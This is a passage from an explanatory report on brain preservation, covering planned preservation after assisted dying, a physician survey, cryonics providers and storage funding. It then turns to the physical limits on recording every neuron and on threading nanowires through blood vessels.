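The fourth step is the weak point. Drugs taken by mouth sometimes take hours to kill, and as the client's breathing fails, the brain may be starved of oxygen before the twelve minutes begin. Declaring death can also use up some of the time. If the nurse waited five minutes after the last heartbeat, as surgeons usually do before taking organs, and the surgery took another four and a half, only two and a half minutes would remain.

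Doctors in Canada, Spain and the Netherlands may inject the drugs, which is faster. Oregon, Vermont and Switzerland accept patients who live elsewhere. Arizona and Michigan, where Alcor and the Cryonics Institute are based, do not allow assisted dying.

Nectome's pigs were young and healthy, and Harms believes that none of them died from drugs taken by mouth. A human client is more likely to be old, with narrowed arteries and a failing heart. Harms bought two preservations even though he sees a 45% chance that full perfusion will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and a 75% chance that Nectome will lose significant parts of many early clients' brains while it learns.

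Planned preservation also excludes many people. It can't help anyone who dies in an accident or of a sudden heart attack. Most people with advanced dementia can no longer consent by the time they have six months to live, and by then the disease has destroyed much of what they would want to save.

### What 334 physicians think

A terminally ill patient who wants heparin before death needs a doctor willing to prescribe it. In October 2025, Andrew McKenzie, who works for Sparks, surveyed 334 US physicians through Sermo, an online platform for healthcare professionals. Of these, 150 worked in primary care and 184 in other specialties.

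| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe blood thinners to terminal patients to improve preservation | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| Start before cardiac arrest, for patients who combine preservation with assisted dying | 44.3% | 28.8% |
| Preservation can be consistent with compassionate care | 58.1% | 20.1% |
| Comfortable with patients choosing preservation | 49.1% | 30.0% |
| Preservation is a plausible route to future revival | 27.9% | 47.0% |

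Support for starting before cardiac arrest is surprisingly high, given that the procedure would itself end the patient's life. Physicians who more often discussed the end of life with patients were slightly more likely to support it. But approving of an idea in a survey is very different from taking part, and the law has not changed since.

The physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for future revival. Those who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, either because the evidence had persuaded them or because people who already like the idea read more about it. Few physicians study how the brain stores memories, so their views on medical practice are more informative than this estimate.

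The number is also easy to misuse. The German cryonics company Tomorrow Bio cites the survey on its website to claim that physicians see a "relevant chance" of revival working. But the estimate concerned whether the information would survive, which is only one of the things revival requires. It also assumed ideal conditions, which very few cryonics patients have had.

### What the providers offer

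Alcor and the Cryonics Institute are the largest cryonics organisations. Harms estimates that each has preserved roughly 250 people over about 50 years. *Over 30 people paid 200 thousand euros each to be hibernated* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Bio, founded in Berlin in 2020, works with a storage site in Switzerland run by the European Biostasis Foundation. Nectome had not preserved any clients by April 2026, though it hoped to begin that year.

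| Provider | Method | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor, Arizona | Cryoprotectant without fixation | Liquid nitrogen | About $80,000 for the head or $220,000 for the body in 2024 |
| Cryonics Institute, Michigan | Cryoprotectant without fixation | Liquid nitrogen | About $28,000 for the body in 2024; a team at the bedside costs extra |
| Tomorrow Bio, Germany | Cryoprotectant without fixation | Close to −196 °C, in Switzerland | €200,000 |
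| Sparks, Oregon | Fixation | Brain in refrigerated fluid; body in a freezer | $45,000 for the brain or $100,000 with the body |
| Nectome, Oregon | Fixation, then cryoprotectant, only after an assisted death | Whole body at −32 °C | $250,000 |

Sparks and Nectome include different services in their prices. Sparks's price covers flying technicians to a funeral home anywhere in the continental United States, and the company offers assisted dying at its own facility. Nectome has no emergency service, and its clients pay separately for doctors, travel and the funeral. In the spring of 2026, it sold some preservations in advance for as little as $20,000. Lifeboat Foundation quotes Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, as saying that clients would also have to donate their bodies to research.

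Someone who already has a contract with Alcor or the Cryonics Institute can combine the two models. Song advises people to keep their emergency arrangements and add a clause to their life insurance that pays out early if they become terminally ill. They could use the money for a planned preservation, or for the emergency service if they die without warning. Oregon law also forbids insurers to penalise a patient for an assisted death, which matters because many people pay for cryonics with life insurance.

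For someone expected to die within months and eligible for assisted dying, prompt fixation has the best evidence that it would preserve the brain's wiring. Everyone else has to choose between methods whose results after a long delay range from uncertain to visibly bad.

### Keeping bodies cold and paying for it

The worst known storage failure happened at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California kept clients in an underground vault at a cemetery. Nine bodies thawed after relatives stopped paying, and some families did not find out until years later. They sued Nelson and won. James Bedford's body was not among those that thawed because his family had taken charge of it.

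The storage equipment can be very simple. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026) describes the steel cylinders at a storage site in Arizona, which are almost three metres tall and have no power supply. Somebody tops up the liquid nitrogen once a week. A power cut therefore does no immediate harm, but the bodies would eventually thaw if nitrogen deliveries stopped for a long time.

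Nectome's freezers would need electricity, but Song says a fixed body would be stable for months at room temperature, long enough for an open-casket funeral before storage. Harms gives a more cautious estimate of at least weeks.

Nectome's long-term claims are bolder. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), the company's researchers project that key molecules might degrade by only 0.1% in about 6,000 years at −35 °C. By the earlier rule of thumb, that is equivalent to about 130 years at room temperature, so the projection can hold only if the molecules are extremely stable or the reactions slow down much more than the rule predicts.

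Keeping a body cold costs little. Harms estimates about $180 a year per person for liquid nitrogen in a shared cylinder, and about $100 for electricity in an industrial freezer that holds 30 bodies. Buildings and staff cost more, and somebody has to pay for them long after everyone who knew the client has died.

Since Chatsworth, the usual solution has been to collect the money in advance and invest it. Nectome plans to set aside 100 times the annual cost of storage for each person, in a fund controlled by a separate non-profit organisation. Harms expects this to be about $30,000 per person, so spending 1% a year would provide $300. The fund should last indefinitely if its investments beat inflation by more than 1% a year, but it could still fail through fraud, a market collapse, or storage costs that rise faster than other prices. Harms says existing cryonics organisations have already had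 trouble with old contracts whose fixed payments no longer covered their costs.

Nectome also plans to ask each client what should happen if it can no longer protect their body. Some may prefer cremation to being kept by strangers, while others may want to stay preserved whoever is in charge.

Neither the non-profit nor its fund existed when Nectome began selling preservations in March 2026. The company intends to put money into the fund only when it preserves somebody, so a healthy 40-year-old who bought a preservation that spring may need Nectome to stay in business for another 40 years.

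## Physical limits on recording every neuron

A continuous backup would need sensors that can record the neurons of a living brain without harming it. The largest recordings from people have captured about 200 neurons at once, out of more than 80 billion. Physics limits how far away an electrode can detect a spike and how much heat and foreign material a brain can tolerate, but it doesn't clearly rule out recording every neuron.

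*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) works out the physical limits on recording every spike of every neuron in a mouse brain to the nearest millisecond. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. The paper describes its assumptions as first approximations that are open to debate.

Some of the paper's figures are out of date. In 2013, electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once, and microscopes could follow at most a few thousand in a moving mouse. Both numbers have since grown a great deal, and the paper's figures for chips' power consumption are just as old. Its estimates of how brain tissue behaves are less dated, because a neuron's signal still fades over the same distance and blood carries away the same amount of heat.

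### How much data a brain produces

The fastest neurons fire 500 times a second or more, so Marblestone and colleagues assumed a recorder would check each neuron 1,000 times a second. If each check produces one bit (spike or no spike), recording every neuron in a mouse brain produces 75 billion bits per second.

Nearly all of those bits would be zeros, so a computer could compress them. The entropy, *H*, is the smallest average number of bits per second that can hold the same information:

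H = f × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

where *f* is the number of checks per second and *p* is the chance that a check finds a spike. For a neuron that fires five times a second, *p* is 0.005 and *H* is about 45 bits per second, less than a twentieth of the original 1,000. A quick check gives a similar answer. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one millisecond in a second, so a list of five spike times takes about 50. A neuron that fires 500 times a second can't be compressed at all, because *p* is then 0.5 and *H* is the full 1,000 bits.

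Marblestone and colleagues made estimates only for the mouse brain. The human figures in this section are scaled up from theirs, assuming 80 billion neurons and a brain volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres. Recording every neuron would produce about 10 terabytes of raw data per second. Compressed to 45 bits per neuron per second, the record would grow by about 14 exabytes (14 billion gigabytes) a year.

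The true figure depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Marblestone and colleagues cite an estimate that neurons in the primate neocortex can sustain only 0.16 spikes per second on average. If that rate held across the whole brain, the formula would give about 2 bits per neuron per second, and a year's record would take less than one exabyte. Neurons also tend to fire together, which would allow further compression.

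Even at the higher rate, 80 years of activity would take up about 1.1 zettabytes (1,100 exabytes). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single scan of a human brain's synapses would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Storing a lifetime of spikes might therefore be no harder than storing one detailed scan.

Getting the data out of the head is harder. Electrodes measure a continuously changing voltage, which takes far more data than a list of spikes. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 channels and produces about 200 million bits per second. That is nearly 200,000 per channel, compared with the 1,000 per neuron that Marblestone and colleagues assumed. Much of the voltage is random noise, so lossless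 compression can shrink the data by less than a factor of ten. The N1 can transmit only about one million bits per second, so it must discard most of the signal inside the head. A backup that worked this way would permanently lose any spike the implant failed to detect.

### How far away an electrode can detect a spike

When a neuron fires, an electrode right beside it measures a change of 0.1 to 1 millivolt. The signal fades quickly with distance, falling to about 37% of its strength every 28 micrometres. Meanwhile, random electrical noise and the activity of other neurons make the voltage fluctuate by 10 to 20 microvolts or more. An electrode can detect a neuron only if the neuron's signal is larger than these fluctuations, which gives a maximum range:

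r_max = r₀ ln(SINR)

Here *r₀* is the 28 micrometres, and SINR is the ratio of the signal beside the neuron to the background fluctuations. With a SINR of 100, about the best that electrodes achieved in 2013, the range is 130 micrometres. This roughly matches experiments, in which silicon probes detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160. Because the range grows with the logarithm of the SINR, electrodes with ten times the SINR would extend it only to 190 micrometres.

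Marblestone and colleagues imagined dividing a whole mouse brain into cubes 150 micrometres wide, with an electrode at the centre of each, so that even the corners would be within recording range. This would take about 130,000 electrodes.

But each of those electrodes would pick up about 800 neurons, and a computer would have to work out which neuron produced each spike. This process, called spike sorting, relies on small differences in the size and shape of the spikes. If 800 neurons each fire five times a second and each spike lasts two milliseconds, about eight spikes are under way at any moment, and the electrode measures only their sum.

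Marblestone and colleagues used information theory to check whether perfect spike sorting was possible. For the 400 most distant neurons, the electrode's signal could carry at most 40,000 bits per second. Identifying every spike would take 400,000 bits per second without compression, or 20,000 with ideal compression. Perfect sorting is therefore only just possible in principle, and it is much harder in practice because spikes from different neurons look alike and spikes from the same neuron vary.

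"Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording" (2013) suggests a rough limit of 100 neurons per electrode, so recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 750,000 electrodes. The algorithms available at the time might have managed ten neurons per electrode at best, which would raise the number to 7.5 million. At the same ratios, a human brain would need roughly 1 to 8 billion recording sites.

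Even the upper figure may be too low. With 100 neurons per electrode, an average of one spike is under way at a time, but if the neurons fire independently, more than four in five spikes will partly overlap another. With ten neurons, about one in six will. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) repeats the calculation with three neurons per electrode, which would mean about 27 billion sites in a human. The 28 recent experiments it tabulates all averaged fewer than two neurons per electrode.

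Sorting works best with several electrodes per neuron. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* reports that Neuropixels, a widely used type of silicon probe, often detect the same neuron at more than a dozen sites. A newer version packs the sites ten times more densely. *Ultra-high density electrodes improve detection, yield, and cell type specificity* reports that, in the visual cortex of mice, this version detected about three times as many neurons that responded to images.

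A backup would also have to keep track of which neuron is which for decades. The shape of a neuron's spikes can change within a single recording session, so the software that assigns spikes to neurons could gradually confuse one neuron with another.

### How much heat a brain can take

Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for hours without severe damage. Blood, the main coolant, removes about 38 milliwatts from each gram of brain for each degree of warming, according to Marblestone and colleagues. A mouse brain weighs half a gram, so a recorder inside it can give off up to about 40 milliwatts of heat.

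The same calculation gives a limit of about 95 watts for a human brain, six times what the brain uses and roughly as much heat as a person's whole body gives off at rest. This assumes the heat is spread evenly through the brain. A single implant heats only the tissue around it, so its limit is much lower. Sen and colleagues put the limit for an implant of a few cubic centimetres at about 70 milliwatts, allowing a rise of 1 °C. *BrainDistill* (2026) gives 15 to 40 milliwatts for a rise of 2 °C.

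A plain wire that leads to an amplifier outside the skull adds almost no heat to the brain, but an amplifier inside the brain heats it noticeably. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a simple amplifier needs at least 60 billionths of a watt to keep its own noise low enough. One for each of the mouse's 7.5 million sites would use about 500 milliwatts in total, more than ten times the limit.

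In a human brain, 8 billion such amplifiers would give off about 480 watts, five times the limit of 95 watts. With 100 neurons per site, the theoretical minimum would be 48 watts, but real amplifiers draw six to ten times the minimum, so the total would still be well over the limit. Making the amplifiers smaller wouldn't lower the minimum, which depends on thermal noise and the supply voltage. A lower voltage would help somewhat.

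### How much room there is

Marblestone and colleagues assumed that a recorder could displace at most 1% of the brain's volume. They called this a first guess, because the experiments they knew of had displaced less than 0.1%.

In a human, 1% of the brain's volume is 12 cubic centimetres. Divided among 8 billion recording sites, that gives each site the volume of a cube about 11 micrometres wide, roughly the size of a small cell. That volume has to include the site's wire, which may be centimetres long.

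Total volume is also a poor measure of the damage. A thin sheet of electronics could take up almost no space and still cut the fibres that connect distant regions, and a needle that tears a blood vessel can cause a stroke. Kaszás and colleagues therefore propose a more direct measure, the "butcher number", which is the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records.

The estimated butcher number, the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded, is roughly 190 to 290 for the electrode arrays that surgeons have implanted in paralysed people. For Neuropixels in human patients, it is 6 to 9. The best devices in animals, which use carbon fibres or thin flexible threads, reach about 1.5. Recording every neuron would require a number below 0.05, but all 28 experiments in the table destroyed more neurons than they recorded. The estimates are based on the size of the probe and the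 insertion tool, not on counts of dead cells.

Recording every neuron would be hard even in a small region. Researchers inserted 64 flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes into the visual cortex of a mouse and identified 987 neurons in one cubic millimetre, a volume that contains about 92,000. Up to 90% of those may be nearly silent, but Kaszás and colleagues estimate that the electrodes captured only 5 to 10% of the active ones. The threads were too soft to enter the brain on their own, so the researchers pushed them in with tungsten wires, which destroyed at least 4% of the tissue.

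Researchers disagree about whether better needles could solve this. Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* that rigid electrodes made from existing materials should be able to record essentially every neuron in the cortex. Their calculation covers mechanical strength, noise and heat. UC San Diego's *Wired to Think* describes the proposed probes as microscopically thin diamond needles and calls the approach feasible for rodents and small primates.

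Kaszás and colleagues think this many rigid needles would cause too much inflammation and scarring. A few thin fibres usually cause little reaction, but one study found measurable scarring and stretched neurons around a row of just 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick. Nobody has tested thousands of fibres packed closely together, so their prediction is also an extrapolation, but it is based on observations of living tissue rather than, as with the case for diamond needles, calculations for probes that did not yet exist.

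Neither argument shows how to reach every neuron in a human. Kleinfeld and colleagues say that recording from the brainstem would require better flexible electrodes, at least in animals that move. One alternative is to thread nanowires through the blood vessels, which reach every part of the brain.

### The largest recordings so far

No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and they are too slow to capture every spike.

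The table compares the largest recordings with the 80 billion neurons of a human brain. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Shortfall in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in a person | 202, during surgery | Nearly 9 |
| Electrodes in animals | About 1,400 in the largest experiment that Kaszás and colleagues list; several thousand according to Zanichelli and colleagues | 7 to 8 |
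| Calcium imaging in mice | About 1 million | Nearly 5 |

Calcium imaging is poorly suited to backup, although it looks far ahead of other recording methods. When a neuron fires a spike, calcium enters it. Researchers use proteins that glow in response and film the glow through a microscope. The method usually takes only 1 to 30 images per second, so it misses many individual spikes.

Brain tissue also scatters light, so researchers often use intense pulses of infrared laser light to see deeper. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that one pulse per neuron per millisecond would put 10 watts into a mouse brain, 250 times the heat limit. Brighter indicators could reduce this to about 100 milliwatts, still above the limit.

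Implants for patients have far fewer channels than a backup would need. Vance recounts in *The Merge* that on January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. That implant, the N1, has 1,024 channels, six to seven orders of magnitude fewer than the 1 to 8 billion a backup would need.

Some arrays have more electrodes, but they don't always record more neurons. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a head-mounted device with 5,376 channels on the surface of the brain, where electrodes mostly pick up the averaged activity of many cells. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* describes a chip that detected spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once in a piece of mouse retina laid on top of it. Electronics can therefore handle tens of thousands of electrodes, at least outside the body,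 but getting that many into a living brain is much harder.

Implants that record only a small fraction of the brain's neurons are already useful. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak with her grandchildren on the phone. The company says its technology has transferred information at more than 200 bits per second. By the entropy formula, the spikes of four or five neurons contain about that much information, although a decoder's output and a raw list of spikes are different kinds of information. A few hundred neurons are enough for typing and speech, so companies that treat paralysis have little reason to try to record billions.

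A lifelong backup would also need implants that work for decades or can be replaced repeatedly. In October 2026, Paradromics reported more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep, which is a good result for a medical device but much shorter than a human lifetime.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that a 2011 paper extended this trend and predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. That prediction has come true. At the same pace, it would take about 200 years to get from 202 neurons to 80 billion. A new method could shorten that time, or the trend could stall as probes reach the limits of what tissue can tolerate.

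Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They are more optimistic about mapping the brain's structure, because researchers can slice a chemically fixed brain and take as long as they need to image it, without having to keep it alive, cool or supplied with blood.

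## Nanowires threaded through blood vessels

Blood vessels run close to almost every neuron, so a sensor inside one could get near neurons without cutting through brain tissue. The average neuron is less than 20 micrometres from the nearest vessel, according to Physics World's *Tiny probe measures deep-brain activity from inside a blood vessel* (2023). At 20 micrometres, an electrode should still pick up about half the signal it would get right beside the cell.

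Recording brain signals from inside blood vessels dates back to at least 1973. *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation* (Thielen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that year in which researchers guided a magnet-tipped catheter, a thin flexible tube, into the brain arteries of baboons and a sedated patient. In baboons, the catheter measured signals of about 200 microvolts, compared with 50 on the scalp. But it was 0.6 mm wide, more than 50 times as wide as capillaries, the smallest vessels.

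### The bouquet of wires

The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás of New York University proposed a way to reach the capillaries in a patent application, *Brain-Machine Interface Systems and Methods* (Llinás, 2004). It would work as follows:

1. Entry. A doctor puts a catheter into an artery, for example in the groin, and pushes it up to the brain.
2. Release. A compartment at the tip opens and lets out a bundle of insulated wires. They are up to 3 cm long and as thin as half a micrometre.
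3. Spread. Each wire ends in a small bare cup that acts as a sail. The blood pulls the wires into smaller and smaller vessels, where they fan out like a bouquet.
4. Sensing. The cup is also the electrode, and it senses the voltage of nearby neurons through the vessel wall.
5. Transmission. Electronics near the catheter's tip amplify the signals, turn them into ones and zeros, and send them out of the body along a single thicker wire.

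Llinás calculated that about three million wires, each half a micrometre wide, would fit in a catheter 1 mm wide. The geometry is right, but the wires would leave almost no room in the catheter for the electronics.

He expected signals to cross the vessel wall easily because small vessels have pores that let charged particles through. This argument is weak for the brain, where the blood-brain barrier seals most capillaries much more tightly. Still, Thielen and colleagues report that in pigs, the wall of a large vein weakened test signals by only 7.5 to 24%, depending on their frequency. The wall may therefore weaken signals less than the distance it adds between the wire and the neurons.

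The electronics would also discard much of what a backup needs. They record only whether the voltage is above a threshold, which removes the differences in spike size and shape that spike sorting relies on. Llinás suggests ignoring any wire that shows no activity for a set time, such as ten seconds. If a neuron fires at random an average of 0.16 times a second, the estimated average for the primate neocortex, about a fifth of the gaps between its spikes will be longer than ten seconds.

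These shortcuts made sense for Llinás, who wanted to diagnose brain disorders, treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain, and help people control computers and artificial limbs. *Neuro-vascular central nervous recording/stimulating system* (Nakao, Llinás and colleagues, 2005) likewise presents the method as a tool for basic and medical neuroscience. No researcher appears to have published a detailed design for extending it to continuous backup.

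### Frogs and polymer wires

Nakao and colleagues tested the idea on frogs. According to Thielen and colleagues, Nakao's team first put four platinum-iridium wires, each 20 micrometres wide, into the artery beside the sciatic nerve. When they stimulated the nerve, the wires detected its response with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30. The noise was similar to that of much larger silver electrodes on the nerve's surface.

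They then put two to four much thinner wires, 0.6 to 1 micrometre wide, into the vessels of a spinal cord in a dish. The wires picked up responses of 0.5 to 2 millivolts, larger than those at the cord's surface. In a 2009 follow-up, Watanabe and colleagues from the same group examined the wires' mechanical properties to make sure they could be placed properly, and confirmed that recordings from inside the vessels resembled those from the surface.

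These responses were field potentials, the combined voltage of many neurons. *Wiring the Brain at the Nanoscale* (2005), a press release from the US National Science Foundation, wrongly presented them as the activity of individual neurons. The spinal cord was also outside the body, so the experiment could not show whether a living animal's circulation would spread the wires safely.

The researchers hoped to replace platinum with polymers that conduct electricity and bend in an electric field, so that a doctor could steer them. *Wiring the Brain at the Nanoscale* promised polymer wires 20 to 30 times smaller than the platinum ones. The steerable strip the group demonstrated recorded about as well as silver wires but was 15 micrometres wide, too wide for a human capillary. Ruddy, Watanabe and colleagues continued the work with Llinás in *Production of Conducting Polymer Nanowires for Use as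 Intravascular Neural Recording Electrodes*.

### Probes in living animals and people

The closest thing to Llinás's proposal that has worked in a living brain is a flexible mesh described in *Ultraflexible endovascular probes for brain recording through micrometer-scale vasculature* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Anqi Zhang developed it with the chemist Charles Lieber at Harvard. The mesh has 16 platinum electrodes, each 80 micrometres long, spread over 1 cm. The researchers loaded it into a fine catheter, flushed it into a rat's brain artery with salt water, and withdrew the catheter. The mesh then unfolded against the vessel wall.

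In anaesthetised rats, the probe detected field potentials and the spikes of single neurons. It also tracked where seizures started when the researchers induced them by injecting penicillin. Physics World reports that the probe did not substantially reduce blood flow. None of the rats developed neurological problems, and the blood-brain barrier stayed intact. These results are encouraging, but the researchers examined tissue only up to 28 days after implantation, which is very short for a device meant to last a lifetime. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the recordings were excellent.

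The probe did not reach capillaries. Zhang and colleagues describe the vessels it entered as narrower than 100 micrometres, but *Tiny, ultra-flexible neural probes without cranial surgery open up new potentials* (Jackson, 2023) reports that it could target the roughly 5% of a rat's brain vessels that are wider than that. Narrower vessels would need smaller and softer probes.

Devices for people are much larger. The Stentrode, made by Synchron, is a stent (a mesh tube that expands to hold itself in a vessel) with electrodes attached. It sits in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* (Landeira-Suquia, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which four severely paralysed people used the Stentrode with an eye tracker to write emails and manage their money. There were no serious adverse events in the first year.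 But the electrodes are an estimated 260 to 680 micrometres from brain tissue, well beyond the range for detecting single spikes.

Researchers are now working in smaller vessels. The University of Osaka's *Less invasive brainwave recording breakthrough* (2025) describes recordings from both surface and deep veins. The experiments placed wires in pig veins as narrow as half a millimetre, and Landeira-Suquia and colleagues report that these wires gave clearer signals than wires in the large sinus.

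*Intravascular delivery of an ultraflexible neural electrode array* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of single neurons in sheep, made with a probe that travels through the veins and then pierces the vessel wall to enter the brain. This avoids opening the skull but gives up the main advantage of staying in the vessels.

| Device | Location | Recording sites | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
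| Stentrode | Large vein in people | 16 | Groups of neurons |
| Osaka wires | Small and deep veins in pigs | 2 | Groups of neurons |
| Zhang and colleagues' mesh | Small arteries in rats | 16 | Groups and single neurons |
| Wang and colleagues' probe | Brain tissue in sheep, reached through a vein | 30 | Groups and single neurons |

A human backup might need 8 billion sites, half a billion times as many as the rat probe has.

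### Transistors and recording inside a cell

Lieber's laboratory also developed sensors from silicon nanowires. Each sensor is a field-effect transistor, in which a nearby voltage controls a current. The nanowire carries a small current between two metal contacts. When a neuron beside it fires, the change in voltage makes the silicon conduct slightly better or worse, and electronics measure the change in current.

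Because the wire turns voltage into current where the neuron fires, the sensor can be extremely small. Neurotech Reports describes transistors with a sensing area of 0.06 square micrometres, some only 3 micrometres apart. They could distinguish activity in a neuron's cell body from activity in its branches and follow spikes along axons. In MIT Technology Review's *Nanowires Listen In on Neurons* (2006), the neuroengineer Todd Pappas called the ability to sense both a neuron's inputs and its output "a great leap forward".

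Such transistors could in principle go into flexible probes. *Interfacing with the Brain*, a 2025 review, describes nanowire transistors built into soft polymer scaffolds. But a transistor needs power and at least two electrical connections, so transistors make the wiring problem worse unless many of them share wires. The probe that Zhang and colleagues put in rats used ordinary platinum electrodes.

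All recordings from blood vessels so far come from outside the neurons. An electrode beside a neuron measures voltage changes of a millivolt at most and mainly detects the neuron's spikes. An electrode inside the neuron measures changes of around 100 millivolts during a spike. It also detects the much smaller changes caused by incoming signals, even signals too weak to make the neuron fire. This could reveal the strength of individual synapses, which an ordinary activity record shows only indirectly.

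*Vertical nanowire electrode arrays as a scalable platform for intracellular interfacing* reports a chip whose upright nanowires recorded from inside several mammalian neurons at once. Robinson, Jorgolli and Park (2013), in *Nanowire electrodes for high-density stimulation and measurement of neural circuits*, discuss how such wires might be used in future brain implants. To record this way, a wire in a capillary would have to pierce both the vessel wall and the neuron's membrane. Recording from every neuron would therefore require billions of holes in the blood-brain barrier.

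### Why eight billion wires would not fit

The following is a rough calculation, not a published design. Suppose each of the 8 billion sites has its own wire, 10 cm long, and the wires together take up 1% of the brain's volume, or 12 cubic centimetres:

- Volume of each wire: 12 cm³ ÷ 8 billion = 1,500 cubic micrometres.
- Cross-section of each wire: 1,500 ÷ 100,000 micrometres of length = 0.015 square micrometres.
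- Diameter of each wire: √(4 × 0.015 ÷ π) ≈ 0.14 micrometres, or 140 nanometres including insulation.
- Cross-section of the bundle: 8 billion × 0.015 square micrometres = 1.2 square centimetres, with no gaps between the wires.

Blood reaches the brain through two carotid arteries, each about 5 mm wide, and two vertebral arteries of 3 to 4 mm. Their combined cross-section is about 0.6 square centimetres, so the bundle would not fit even if the arteries carried no blood.

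Using fewer, thicker wires would not help if they still took up 1% of the brain's volume. One percent is about 12 cubic centimetres, so wires 10 cm long would have a total cross-section of about 1.2 square centimetres however many there were. To leave most of each artery open, the wires would have to take up far less than 1%.

The 1% allowance is also too generous for this method. Blood makes up only about 4 or 5% of the brain's volume, so 12 cubic centimetres of wire would fill a fifth to a quarter of the space inside its vessels. Llinás's half-micrometre wires would be even worse. At three million per catheter, 8 billion of them would need about 2,700 catheters.

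### Lost signals in thin wires

A 140-nanometre wire would also be a poor conductor. If half its width were platinum and the rest insulation, a 10 cm length would have a resistance of about 2.8 million ohms. The random motion of electrons in the metal would produce about 15 microvolts of noise over the range of frequencies needed to detect spikes, which is as much as the usual background fluctuations. The actual noise would be higher, because very thin metal conducts less well than this estimate assumes.

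Leakage would be a bigger problem. Only 35 nanometres of insulation would separate the metal from the blood, so the insulation would act as a capacitor and let rapidly changing signals through. Over 10 cm, ordinary plastic insulation would have a capacitance of about 24 picofarads. The tip picks up the neuron's signal through its own capacitance, which is less than 1 picofarad for a smooth platinum tip with a surface of one square micrometre. The wire would therefore lose more than 95% of the signal before it reached an amplifier.

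A rough coating reduces the loss by giving the tip more surface area, so the frog experiments used platinum black. Shorter wires also reduce the loss, so Llinás wanted the amplifiers close to the catheter's tip. He warned that signals could still spread between channels, especially with many small electrodes.

### Steering through the branches

Zhang's first probes crumpled when she tried to thread them into a vessel. According to Huckins in *A New Device Records Brain Activity from Inside Blood Vessels*, Zhang solved this with a guidewire, then found that the wire's thickness affected how much the probe curved. A thin guidewire sent the probe into a sharply branching artery, and a thick one sent it into a straighter one. This method can steer the probe at only one branch point. Zhang planned to try attaching a magnetic particle to the tip and steering it from outside.

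A wire has to pass many branch points to reach a particular capillary. If it passed ten and drifted at random into one of two vessels at each, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching its target.

Llinás did not intend to aim each wire, so the wires would spread at random. That might be good enough to control a computer, but it would leave large gaps in a backup. If 8 billion wires landed at random among 8 billion sites, about 37% of the sites would get no wire. Covering 99% of the sites would take about 37 billion wires. Blood flow would probably make the coverage more uneven, because vessels with more flow would carry more of the wires.

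### Clots and blocked capillaries

Llinás says that the wires are too thin to interfere with blood flow. A half-micrometre wire does take up only 0.25% of the cross-section of a 10-micrometre capillary. But fluid sticks to the surface of a wire, which slows the flow around it. For a simple fluid with a fixed wire in the middle of the vessel, the share of the original flow that remains is

Q/Q₀ = 1 − k⁴ − (1 − k²)² / ln(1/k)

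where *k* is the width of the wire divided by the width of the vessel. Here *k* is 0.05, and the flow falls by a third. Even a 140-nanometre wire would reduce it by more than a fifth. A wire lying against the wall would slow the flow much less. On the other hand, many capillaries are narrower than 10 micrometres, and red blood cells have to squeeze through them one at a time.

Anything foreign in the blood can also cause clots, especially where it disturbs the flow. Landeira-Suquia and colleagues report that people in the Stentrode trial took two anti-clotting drugs from two weeks before implantation until three months afterwards, then aspirin for at least a year. Such drugs increase the risk of bleeding. In rats, a stiff, oversized stent with electrodes caused clots and damaged tissue. In sheep with a Stentrode, 37% of the smaller veins that joined the sinus at the implant became blocked,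 although the animals showed no symptoms.

Veins are generally safer than arteries for such implants because their blood pressure is lower and a clot that breaks loose in a vein travels away from the brain. But Llinás's method depends on arteries, because blood flows from them into the capillaries. In a vein, the flow would push the wires back out.

A large vein can tolerate some tissue growing over an implant. In sheep, a new lining covered most of the Stentrode's struts within two weeks, which helped hold it in place. The same growth could block a capillary. Zhang's soft probes caused no such thickening in 28 days, so flexible materials may avoid the problem. However, Landeira-Suquia and colleagues warn that SU-8, the polymer in those probes, is generally poorly compatible with blood.

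Even if only one wire in 1,000 blocked a capillary, 8 billion wires would block 8 million capillaries. The brain can often route blood around a single blocked capillary, but nobody knows how many scattered blockages it could tolerate.

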